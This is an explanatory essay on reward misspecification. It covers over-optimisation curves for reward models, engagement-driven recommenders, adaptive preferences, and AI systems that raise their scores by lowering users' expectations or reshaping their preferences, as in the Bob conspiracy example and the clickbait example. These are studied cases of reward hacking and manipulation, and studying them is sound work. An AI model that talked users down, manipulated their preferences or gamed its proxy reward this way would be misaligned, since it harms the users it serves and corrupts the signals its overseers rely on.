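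Cross and colleagues show that the loss can be far larger. Optimising a proxy that counts every attribute at least leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. But if people regard a state on that frontier as terrible, optimising some proxy of this kind leads to that state. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a restaurant, with an objective that increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. That objective could still be highest when the system serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

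Their other results concern proxies that agree with people about almost every state. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, giving four possible states. It values three of them exactly as people do but gives the fourth, a collision, the highest score. More generally, in a continuous world, any required level of agreement between the agent's values and people's, short of a perfect match, still allows a catastrophic proxy.

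These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues concede that the proxy in their continuous proof is unnatural, since it matches human values everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst possible state. Still, their result means that a developer cannot infer from high average agreement with human judgments that a reward model is safe to maximise.

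Small errors can also matter when they affect something an agent can do repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal. After reaching the goal, it spends a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, the agent can earn more on average by staying in the intermediate state forever. Human raters could easily introduce this error, because people often approve of a useful step as well as the result.

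### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far answers can be optimised against a reward model before their quality falls. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

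They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For each method, the researchers tracked the distance d between the original and the optimised behaviour. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The gold score R followed these formulas:

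Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of 60,000 would lose about a third of the gain reached at the peak.

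The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. β fell as reward models grew, so larger reward models could be optimised harder before the gold score fell. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but over-optimised about as much. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour had only the same effect as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, because simple noise would have left the gold score rising.

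These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old, but later work has found the same basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, describes the same pattern as typical of training runs, though this is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement. In his account, the reward keeps climbing while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

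The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not describe the relationship neatly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to identify better answers. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 25 per cent.

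To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score reached using each one. The square root of log M fitted the results far better than M or its square root. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the exact curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The trend persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels. The experiment did not test errors that raters share, which are harder to handle than random noise.

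A model supplied the gold score in all of these experiments, so they leave out any gap between what raters mark as better and what they actually want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their proxy and gold models also shared an architecture, and perhaps some mistakes, so the measured losses may be too small. However, the curves assume a fixed reward model, and developers can retrain theirs on fresh comparisons. Under simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance d in k rounds of retraining adds βd log k to the final gold score.

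### Engagement and the impulsive user

Recommender systems optimise revealed preferences such as clicks and watch time. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue that users regret the hours they spend on these platforms only partly because companies care more about revenue than about users. They model a company that wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behaviour.

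Each user in the model has two decision systems. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, while system 1 is impulsive and responds to whatever is on the screen. A user may open an app for a good reason and then keep scrolling on impulse. The user's welfare depends on system 2's judgment, but the platform's data mix behaviour driven by both.

More engagement can mean less value, as a simplified example shows. A woman opens a video app to watch one clip, which is worth 10 to her. Each later clip is worth −1 because she would rather be doing something else, but after every clip she watches another on impulse with probability p. She watches 1/(1 − p) clips on average.

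| Chance of continuing (p) | Average clips watched | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −9 |

If the platform raises p from 0.50 to 0.90 by making its clips more compelling, watch time grows fivefold and nearly all the benefit disappears. At 0.95 she would be better off never opening the app, and she will delete it if she realises this. Kleinberg and his co-authors derive the same pattern, in which changes steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit.

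Longer sessions would reflect a better service if the later clips were worth watching. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that the effect on welfare depends on which features of the content the platform changes, and watch time alone isn't enough to tell whether a change has helped. Their model holds the user's preferences fixed, so it doesn't cover addiction or systems that alter what people want.

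Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that algorithms can predict impulsive (system 1) reactions more easily than considered judgments, because impulsive reactions are faster, more frequent and more similar from one person to the next. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn more about impulses than about considered wishes. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper and is not a new finding. Lerman also links the mechanism to political polarisation and poor adolescent mental health, while noting that researchers still dispute how far social media causes the latter.

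Popularity can also be a poor measure of quality when rankings aren't personalised. Lerman discusses the MusicLab experiment, in which participants listened to songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Songs that got ahead early became more visible and gained still more downloads. A few songs dominated, and the winners varied between groups that started under identical conditions. A song's success among people who saw no ranking was a poor guide to its popularity in these groups, so ranking songs by download counts had made the counts less informative about quality.

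### Can users steer the algorithm?

Users who know that a system is learning from them can try to teach it, for example by skipping what they don't want to see again. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead they must think for this to work. Its model builds on the two systems of Kleinberg and his co-authors. System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 determines for how long.

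One of Shirali's examples is a man who wants calm music while he works. He also loves a singer whose songs distract him but keep him listening longer. The platform earns more when he listens longer, so it recommends the singer. If he refuses those songs, he gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

When enough users share his aim, they can change the recommendations fairly easily. When too few do, refusing pays only if the number of future interactions he takes into account, his effective horizon, is greater than

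r(calm) / [r(calm) − r(singer)]

where r is the benefit he gets from each kind of music. If calm music is worth 10 to him and the singer is worth 8, he must look more than five interactions ahead. If the singer is worth 9.5, he must look more than twenty ahead. A user with a shorter horizon always accepts the tempting item, and the algorithm continues to recommend it. His losses then build up over time, although each one is small.

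A signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes steering easier because refusing is no longer the user's only way to communicate. Suppose the singer's songs hold the man's attention twice as long as calm music does, and the click lowers his payoff by 1. In the case where the singer is worth 8, the horizon he needs falls from five interactions to three and a half.

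Shirali does not test the model on real users, and its assumptions are favourable to them. Users know what benefits them, and the algorithm has an accurate picture of how they are trying to influence it. Even so, many of them fail to steer it. The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. Shirali mentions a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by validating the user's feelings, which may delay progress. A patient's continued use of it does not show that the conversations help.

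### What Twitter users said they wanted

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 users and collected posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had selected for each of them. As a baseline, they used the most recent posts from accounts each person followed. The users then answered questions about both sets, including whether they wanted to see such posts.

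The algorithm amplified anger and hostility. Of the political posts it selected, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological baseline. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer them to the baseline.

Across all posts, however, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement had some value as a measure of what they wanted. It failed mainly on politics, where an angry reply counts as engagement even if the user would rather not have seen the post.

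Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the collected posts by whether each user had said they wanted to see them. The new ranking contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, which supports the view that stated preferences can correct some of the faults of ranking by engagement. But it also favoured posts from the user's own political side, and the researchers warned that it might reinforce echo chambers. Someone who thinks people benefit from hearing opposing views would not see this as a clear improvement, even though it gives users more of what they say they want.

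The re-ranking used posts already collected, and nobody used the resulting feed over weeks or months. It also put little pressure on the measure, since it only sorted a small set of posts for each person. A platform that searched millions of posts for the ones people would say they wanted would optimise stated preferences much harder, and authors would have a reason to write posts that get people to say they want them.

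## Preferences that shrink to fit what is available

A platform that measured and delivered exactly what each person wanted could still leave people badly off if they had learned to want very little. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or weakens in response to the available options, often without noticing. Such a preference can be stable and sincere, so asking again or collecting more ratings won't expose it. A cleaner who has given up hope of better pay may say, truthfully, that she is satisfied with her wages.

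### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, gave the standard account of such preferences in a chapter for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) and then in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016). In the fable behind the book's title, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and says that they are sour. He no longer wants them because he couldn't have them. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. Elster argues that preferences formed this way can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him.

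According to Elster, people find it hard to live with wants they cannot satisfy, and they relieve the tension through a causal process that, in his words, takes place "behind my back". He contrasts this with character planning, in which a person notices the frustration, understands it and sets out to change his own wants, as Stoic and Buddhist writers advised.

Suppose a man fails to get a promotion he wanted. He may decide that the top job was never worth having, which is an adaptive preference. He may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a false belief and doesn't change what he wants. Or he may deliberately reorganise his life to enjoy the free time his lesser job allows, which is character planning. Elster observes that people who plan usually learn to value what they have, while people who adapt devalue what they can't have and often lower their hopes further than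 they need to.

Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. A farm labourer who moves to the city may come to prefer it because he now knows what city life is like, or because he has resigned himself to it. If he moves back and soon prefers the countryside again, his preference was adapting to where he lived. If he still prefers the city, he probably learned something, although Elster notes that addiction can be just as hard to reverse.

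Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but Elster doubts that rulers can produce this contentment on purpose. The subjects adapt because they would find constant frustration intolerable. An AI system can therefore encounter adaptive preferences that neither it nor anyone else set out to create.

When nobody can observe how a preference formed, Elster tentatively proposes a test. A change in someone's options should not turn a strict preference for x over y into a strict preference for y over x. The fox may lose interest in grapes he can't reach, but being unable to reach them gives him no reason to switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. In another of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he would rather be a guard than a free civilian. The change in his options has reversed his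 ranking without giving him a good reason to reverse it.

### When better options make people less satisfied

Elster applies the idea to the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that industrialisation made people's wants grow faster than their ability to satisfy them. The following invented figures fit his assumptions:

| Way of life | Total satisfaction, given pre-industrial wants | Total satisfaction, given industrial wants |
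|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 10 | 4 |
| Industrial | 8 | 7 |
| Industrial, with wider prosperity | 6 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people have the life they like best, and their satisfaction is 10. Afterwards, they can imagine something better than what they have, and their satisfaction has fallen to 7. They still would not go back, since their old life would now give them only 4.

Rankings alone cannot show whether industrialisation was good, because people preferred the old life before it and the new life after it. Adding up satisfaction favours staying pre-industrial, since satisfaction falls from 10 to 7. Elster rejects this conclusion because he thinks people gained autonomy when their wants stopped shrinking to fit their circumstances, and that this gain can be worth some frustration. If only satisfaction mattered, he argues, handing out tranquillisers would be a good way to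 solve social problems.

There is some evidence that opportunity can increase frustration. A classic study of the American army in the Second World War found that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in branches where they had a better chance of it. The usual explanation is that frequent promotions created unrealistic hopes. Elster suggests that soldiers who saw promotion as possible stopped suppressing their wish for it. The finding fits both explanations. Someone who counts only well-founded preferences could set aside disappointment caused by unrealistic hopes, since these rest on a false belief, but not disappointment caused by wanting more.

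### Contentment among people with very little

Amartya Sen makes a similar argument about poverty in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen 1987). He argues that people who see no prospect of change may take pleasure in "small mercies" and limit their desires to what seems feasible, because this protects them from disappointment. Their deprivation then barely registers in a measure of happiness or desire fulfilment, even though they remain underfed or overworked.

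Sen therefore looks at what people can do and be, for example whether they can eat adequately or avoid preventable illness. At the time, Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while India and Pakistan had about 93. Sen calculated that with Africa's ratio of women to men, India would have had about 30 million more women. Satisfaction surveys could not have revealed this loss because only living people can answer them.

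His best-known figures come from a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. He quoted figures in 1985 showing that 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Almost all of the gap came from the vaguer category, since 45.6 per cent of widowers and no widows called their health indifferent, while nearly equal proportions called themselves ill. This pattern is consistent with widows expecting less of their health, because whether people call their health indifferent depends heavily on what they consider normal.

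The figures don't establish that explanation. They include no medical measurements of the same people, and the widows may have been younger, since wives were usually younger than their husbands. Widows may also have felt less free to complain. And a report about health expresses a belief, not a preference, so a mistaken report is closer to the false belief of the man who missed his promotion than to his lowered ambition. Later surveys have found a similar puzzle when comparing Indian states. People in Kerala, who live unusually long, report more illness than the national average, and people in Bihar report less. Low expectations in Bihar could explain part of this, but so could Kerala's older population and better access to diagnosis.

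In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their conditions, they apparently felt no anger about them and did not consider them unhealthy. Afterwards they complained and demanded better services. Nussbaum regards this new dissatisfaction as progress. The change is strong evidence that the women's earlier silence did not mean their conditions were good for them. It doesn't show how much they had stopped wanting better conditions and how much they hadn't known that better ones were possible.

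### Do people devalue what they give up?

Psychologists have studied a related process since 1956, when Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, choose one of two as a gift, and rate the products again. The women tended to rate the chosen product higher the second time and the rejected one lower. Brehm and many later researchers concluded that choosing something makes people like it more.

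Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this experiment could produce the same result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a person's true values for two art prints are 5.5 and 4.5, but random error leads her to rate both at 5. She then chooses the one she likes better. If her second ratings are accurate, the chosen print rises by half a point and the other falls by the same amount. The gap grows by a full point only because her choice revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed. Chen and Risen also had some people give both sets of ratings before choosing. The gap between the prints they later chose and rejected still grew from the first ratings to the second.

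Later experiments were designed to avoid this problem. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010) had people choose between holiday destinations they could not see, so the choices could not reflect what people already liked. People still rated the destinations they believed they had chosen more highly afterwards, but not when a computer had made the choice. In 2021 a meta-analysis by Hadar Enisman and colleagues combined 43 studies that controlled for Chen and Risen's objection, with about 2,200 participants. The average effect was about 0.4 standard deviations, so choosing does seem to change preferences, though modestly.

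These experiments concern options that people could have had, whereas the fox never had the chance to eat the grapes. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent (2020) came closer to the fable in six experiments with about 1,300 people. They gave some participants false feedback that they had done badly on a test. These participants predicted that a future top score would make them less happy than people who believed they had done well predicted. But when told they had achieved a top score, they were about as happy as the others, so they had underestimated how much success would mean to them.

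### Adaptation to disability and to income

Researchers on happiness have long reported that people adapt to misfortune. A well-known 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 29 people paralysed in accidents with 22 people who were not. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed group rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, and the other group rated theirs at 3.82. The gap struck many readers as small, but the study was tiny and questioned each person only once.

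Studies that follow people for years show less adaptation. In German and British surveys, Richard Lucas (2007) found that life satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations after people developed a long-term disability, and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), also using British data, estimated that people regained about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about a third after a severe one.

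The results for income also vary. Rafael Di Tella, John Haisken-DeNew and Robert MacCulloch (2010) followed 7,812 people in Germany and found that the effect of a change in income on happiness faded over the next four years. But Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi (2016) later studied almost 54,000 people in Germany and found little sign that people adapt to poverty. People's life satisfaction fell when they became poor and stayed low while they were poor.

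This counts against any general claim that poor people become content. However, the Germans in the study could compare poverty with their earlier lives or with the prosperity around them, which someone born into a poor village may be unable to do. Life satisfaction also differs from preference, since a man in a wheelchair can feel cheerful and still want very much to walk.

### Telling resignation from sensible adjustment

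People have to let go of some desires they can't satisfy in order to live well. Rejecting every preference shaped by circumstances would mean rejecting most sensible ones, so a theory needs a criterion for the harmful cases. Philosophers have tried to identify these by a preference's origin, its content, or whether the person endorses it.

Elster identifies adaptive preferences by how they formed, but he admits that he has no positive definition of an autonomous want. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, examines several ways to complete the account. Calling adaptation causal doesn't separate it from character planning, since planning has causes too. Calling it unconscious covers too much, because people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy. Colburn instead proposes that adaptation works only while the person is unaware of it. If the fox realised that he called the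 grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on believing they were sour. By contrast, a man who teaches himself to enjoy a cheaper hobby can know why he did so and still enjoy it.

This is a plausible account of what is wrong with self-deceiving adaptation, but an outsider can rarely check whether it applies to a particular person. It also doesn't show whether that person is badly off. Someone might adapt to a harmless limit without noticing, or live in dreadful circumstances and fully understand how they have lowered her hopes.

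A criterion based on content starts from the life the person accepts. Nussbaum argues that people are entitled to certain basic capabilities, including bodily health and education, even if they have stopped asking for them. This criterion identifies the malnourished women without a theory of how their minds work, but it requires an objective list of goods, which the preference-satisfaction theory does not need.

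Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who argues that disability is not in itself bad for people, shows how a criterion that judges preferences by their content can assume its conclusion. Many disabled people say that they value their lives as they are and would not choose to be non-disabled. Critics dismiss this as adaptation, but Barnes points out that nobody dismisses a woman's contentment with being a woman as adaptation. The critics treat disability differently because they already believe it is bad, so they cannot use adaptation as evidence that it is.

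Barnes's argument rules out automatically dismissing what disabled people say, but it doesn't make every report reliable. In a 2006 study, Dylan Smith and colleagues found that patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, gave life with a colostomy a higher rating than former patients did. Both groups knew the condition from experience, so experience alone does not determine whose judgment should count. The current patients may have adapted to it, or the former patients may remember it as worse than it was.

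Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and he relies on the person's own appraisal of them. For example, a runner whose knees give out may gradually come to love swimming. If she reflects on how this happened and still values swimming, the fact that she would otherwise have kept running is no reason to discount her preference. Bruckner's approach gives the person authority over her own life and explains why adaptation often seems admirable.

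Asking people to reflect on their preferences works less well when circumstances have also shaped the standards by which they judge those preferences. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife has learned from childhood to value obedience. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wishes she didn't have this disobedient desire. On reflection she would side with obedience, although her reluctance to do the dishes may be the more independent desire. Asking her to reflect harder could strengthen what her upbringing taught her.

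Serene Khader warns that outsiders often see adaptive preferences where there are none. A woman who eats after her husband and sons, and takes less, may know she is hungry but have decided that more food isn't worth a quarrel. An aid worker who wrongly concludes that she has lost the desire to eat properly may try to change her attitudes, when what she needs is an income or somewhere else to live.

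Sen's own model of the household supports this warning. It treats the division of food and work as a bargain in which a woman gets less if she would fare badly on her own. She can therefore accept an unequal share while still wanting more. She also gets less if she places little value on her own interests, so real adaptation can make her deprivation worse.

Khader looks for preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably change in better ones. She wants outsiders to treat a preference that seems to fit as a suspicion to discuss with the people concerned, not as permission to overrule them. Combining the three criteria avoids some of the mistakes that come from using any one of them alone, but it still requires a view of what basic flourishing includes and a prediction of what people would choose in better conditions.

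A practical way to test that prediction is to make the missing option available. Elster argues that if someone wants to do something and knows she is free not to, necessity cannot explain why she wants it. A woman who stays at home when she could safely take a paid job gives better evidence of her preference than one who has no such choice. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a habit can outlast the conditions that formed it. A reward model usually has no information about which other ways of living were available to the person who asked.

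### Why it can pay to lower expectations

A system that can influence people's expectations may have a reason to lower them. Suppose a service's satisfaction score is the outcome a person gets minus the outcome they expected. If its budget can either raise the outcome by 2 points or lower the expectation by 10, the service gets a higher score by lowering the expectation.

| How the service spends its budget | Rise in outcome | Fall in expectation | Gain in score |
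|---|---|---|---|
| All on the outcome | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half on each | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| All on the expectation | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the service raises the outcome by x points, it spends 5x and has 10 − 5x left for lowering the expectation. The score therefore rises by x + (10 − 5x) = 10 − 4x. Each point of improvement in the outcome reduces the gain in the score by four, so an optimiser spends nothing on the outcome. The person is then no better off, but the score rises by 10 points, compared with 2 if the service had spent everything on the outcome.

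For example, an assistant might be helping an unemployed man who hopes for a well-paid job. Telling him that the market is terrible is much easier than finding him a better offer, which could take weeks. If he believes it, he may be delighted with an offer he would otherwise have resented. Training could reinforce such discouraging remarks because higher ratings tend to follow them, even if the assistant doesn't intend to mislead him.

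Lowering an expectation is sometimes good advice. If no employer would pay the salary he has in mind, he should hear that before he turns down a reasonable offer. But needless discouragement raises the score in the same way, because the score subtracts his expectation from the outcome. Developers could instead compare the outcome with what he expected at the start, which would remove the reward for talking him down. But they would then ignore anything he had since learned about the market.

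Raising expectations can also raise satisfaction, so real satisfaction is more complicated than a subtraction. In some experiments, for instance, people enjoy a wine more when they believe it is expensive. The example applies only where people judge results against what they expected and where their expectations are easy to change. Organisations can exploit such a measure. Airlines, for example, can make more flights arrive on time by lengthening scheduled flight times instead of flying faster, although this also gives passengers a more realistic arrival time.

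There is little direct evidence of AI systems shrinking people's preferences in this way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant trained to maximise the future satisfaction of Alice, an imaginary user who has asked for help with eating healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, and she ends up content with an unhealthy diet. The paper also includes a formal model of influence, but neither the model nor the example is a measurement of a deployed product.

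No published study appears to show a deployed AI system lowering people's expectations because its training rewarded it for doing so. Satisfaction ratings alone could not reveal this effect, because they would rise whether the service improved or its users came to expect less. Researchers would need to record what people hoped for before they used the system, what they got, and what they hoped for afterwards, and compare these users with similar people who had not used it.

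## How a system can gain by changing the preferences it is scored on

A system can raise its satisfaction score by giving people more of what they want or by changing what they want. For example, it could lower their expectations. A video service could also turn a viewer with broad tastes into a devoted follower of one kind of programme, because it has plenty of such programmes and can easily predict that she will click on them.

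Influence is any change in a person's preferences that would not have happened without the system. It isn't always bad, since a good piano teacher also changes her pupils' preferences. But a scoring rule can reward influence whether or not it benefits the person.

### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers usually describe a system that learns by trial and error with a Markov decision process. This is a model with a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues, whose imaginary assistant left Alice content with an unhealthy diet, replace it with a family of reward functions. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

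- S is the set of states of the world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

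An action can change the person as well as the world, and the same person can score the same step differently at different times. To add up the rewards, someone must first decide which version of the person scores each step.

One natural answer is to let people score each step as they are when it happens. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Over H steps, the system maximises

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H₋₁(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H)

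where θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t. H is the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps the system takes into account. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks come close to this objective, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. The paper also examines seven other objectives, including scoring every step by the person's initial preferences, and finds problems with all of them.

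### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing lets him return to his natural state, or stay there. His rewards depend on which state he is in:

| Bob's current state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
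| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob strongly objects to the content, so the first act of influence scores −100. By the next step he has become a conspiracy theorist, and he gives every later act of influence +100. The totals are:

| Horizon (steps) | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

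Doing nothing earns 10H in total, and influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200, so influence earns more when H is three steps or more. The total includes Bob's initial objection, but his later approval outweighs it, and he approves only because the system ignored that objection and changed his preferences.

A stronger objection from natural Bob would only delay the point at which influence earns the higher score. If he scored the first act of influence at −1,000, influence would still earn more over any horizon of thirteen steps or longer. He could try to prevent this by making his objection grow with the horizon, but influenced Bob could exaggerate his approval in the same way, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

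Bob may not be better off as a conspiracy theorist, even if he scores 100 points at each step. To conclude that he is, we have to assume that a point is worth the same to Bob before and after he changes, and that a good life is the sum of such points. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The scores may also not measure his welfare at all, because they are only what a method for learning rewards might extract from him in each state.

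### Why longer horizons can reward influence

The paper's first theorem shows that Bob's case is not a quirk of the numbers. It covers a finite world in which actions have predictable results, the person has two possible reward functions, and the system can permanently switch the person from the first to the second. Compare two long-run averages:

1. the reward per step that the system can earn after the switch, as the changed person scores it;
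2. the most it can earn per step without ever making the switch, as the original person scores it.

If the average real-time reward per step is higher by any fixed margin after the system changes the person's preferences, then every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change them. The system loses a limited amount of reward while making the change, but the gain keeps growing. If the change loses 1,000 points and then earns an extra half a point per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 2,000 steps.

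The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's example, because he recovers when the system does nothing, but the same reasoning applies. The theorem would apply equally to a music service that taught someone to love Bach, so it doesn't imply that the new preferences are worse. It also describes only the best possible policy, so it doesn't show that a real system would discover the change in preferences that raises its score.

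### Why a shorter horizon doesn't solve the problem

One remedy is to make the system myopic, so that it maximises only the immediate reward. This works in Bob's case, where a system that looks one step ahead does nothing. It also rules out influence that takes many steps, such as getting someone addicted.

However, a system can gain immediately from some kinds of influence. Clickbait is a headline or thumbnail that exaggerates what the content offers. People click on it, feel cheated, and trust later recommendations less. Trust is part of a person's cognitive state, so the system has changed how they score everything it shows them.

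Suppose a trusting reader gives an honest headline 5 points and clickbait 8, but gives only 2 points to anything she sees after clickbait has disappointed her. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait at once and earns 8 + (9 × 2) = 26 points over ten steps. A system that plans all ten steps shows nine honest headlines and then one piece of clickbait, and earns 53. It still ends with clickbait because its plan doesn't account for what happens after the tenth step.

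Lengthening the horizon therefore reduces this kind of influence, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried it partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans far enough ahead to preserve a viewer's trust may also be able to make watching a habit.

A system can have an incentive to influence people at intermediate horizons but not at shorter or longer ones. In an example from the paper's appendix, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 in the third and one point less in each step after that. Influence is the better choice for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse choice for all others. In this case, a developer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the incentive to influence people.

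### Influence without intent

A video service's software can change viewers' tastes even if nobody intends it to and the software has no concept of a taste. Suppose a program tries slightly different ways of choosing videos and keeps whichever leads to the most viewing. If one of them happens to narrow people's interests, and people with narrow interests watch more, the program will keep it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when systems learn to exploit such opportunities during training. They call an incentive present if influence would improve performance, and revealed if the system would learn to act on it under the training method used, given enough data and capacity. An incentive can be present for years without affecting the system's behavior, then begin to affect it when engineers change the training method.

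In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best guess for both in any one round. However, guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. A program trained in the ordinary way passed the test by learning to guess close to zero, because its training corrected only the error in the current round.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The programs now often failed. Copies that guessed too high had made their own later rounds easier, so they performed better when the training selected which copies to keep. The researchers had not changed the measure of performance, and no copy had planned anything.

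The researchers found a similar pattern in a simulated news service. Recommenders chosen by population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than those trained in the ordinary way. The researchers had built the simulation so that recommendations would change users' interests, so the result shows only that a training method can speed up the change. Still, it gives engineers a reason to doubt that a system trained on immediate clicks must be myopic.

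A recommender can also improve its predictions without changing anyone's preferences, by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and lose moderate readers, leaving an audience that is easier to satisfy.

Krueger and his co-authors tried to hide the incentive by moving each program between separate copies of its environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in their simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

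### What counts as manipulation

Whether the system manipulates Bob depends on the definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organises the competing definitions around four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what, then checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward passes through people's preferences. But a system may never act on the incentive, perhaps because it has too little data. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, for example when a language model learns manipulative phrases by imitating internet text.

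Defining intent for a machine is harder. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't require consciousness, and it separates systematic patterns from accidents. One possible test is to change how people respond and see whether the system adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence over them.

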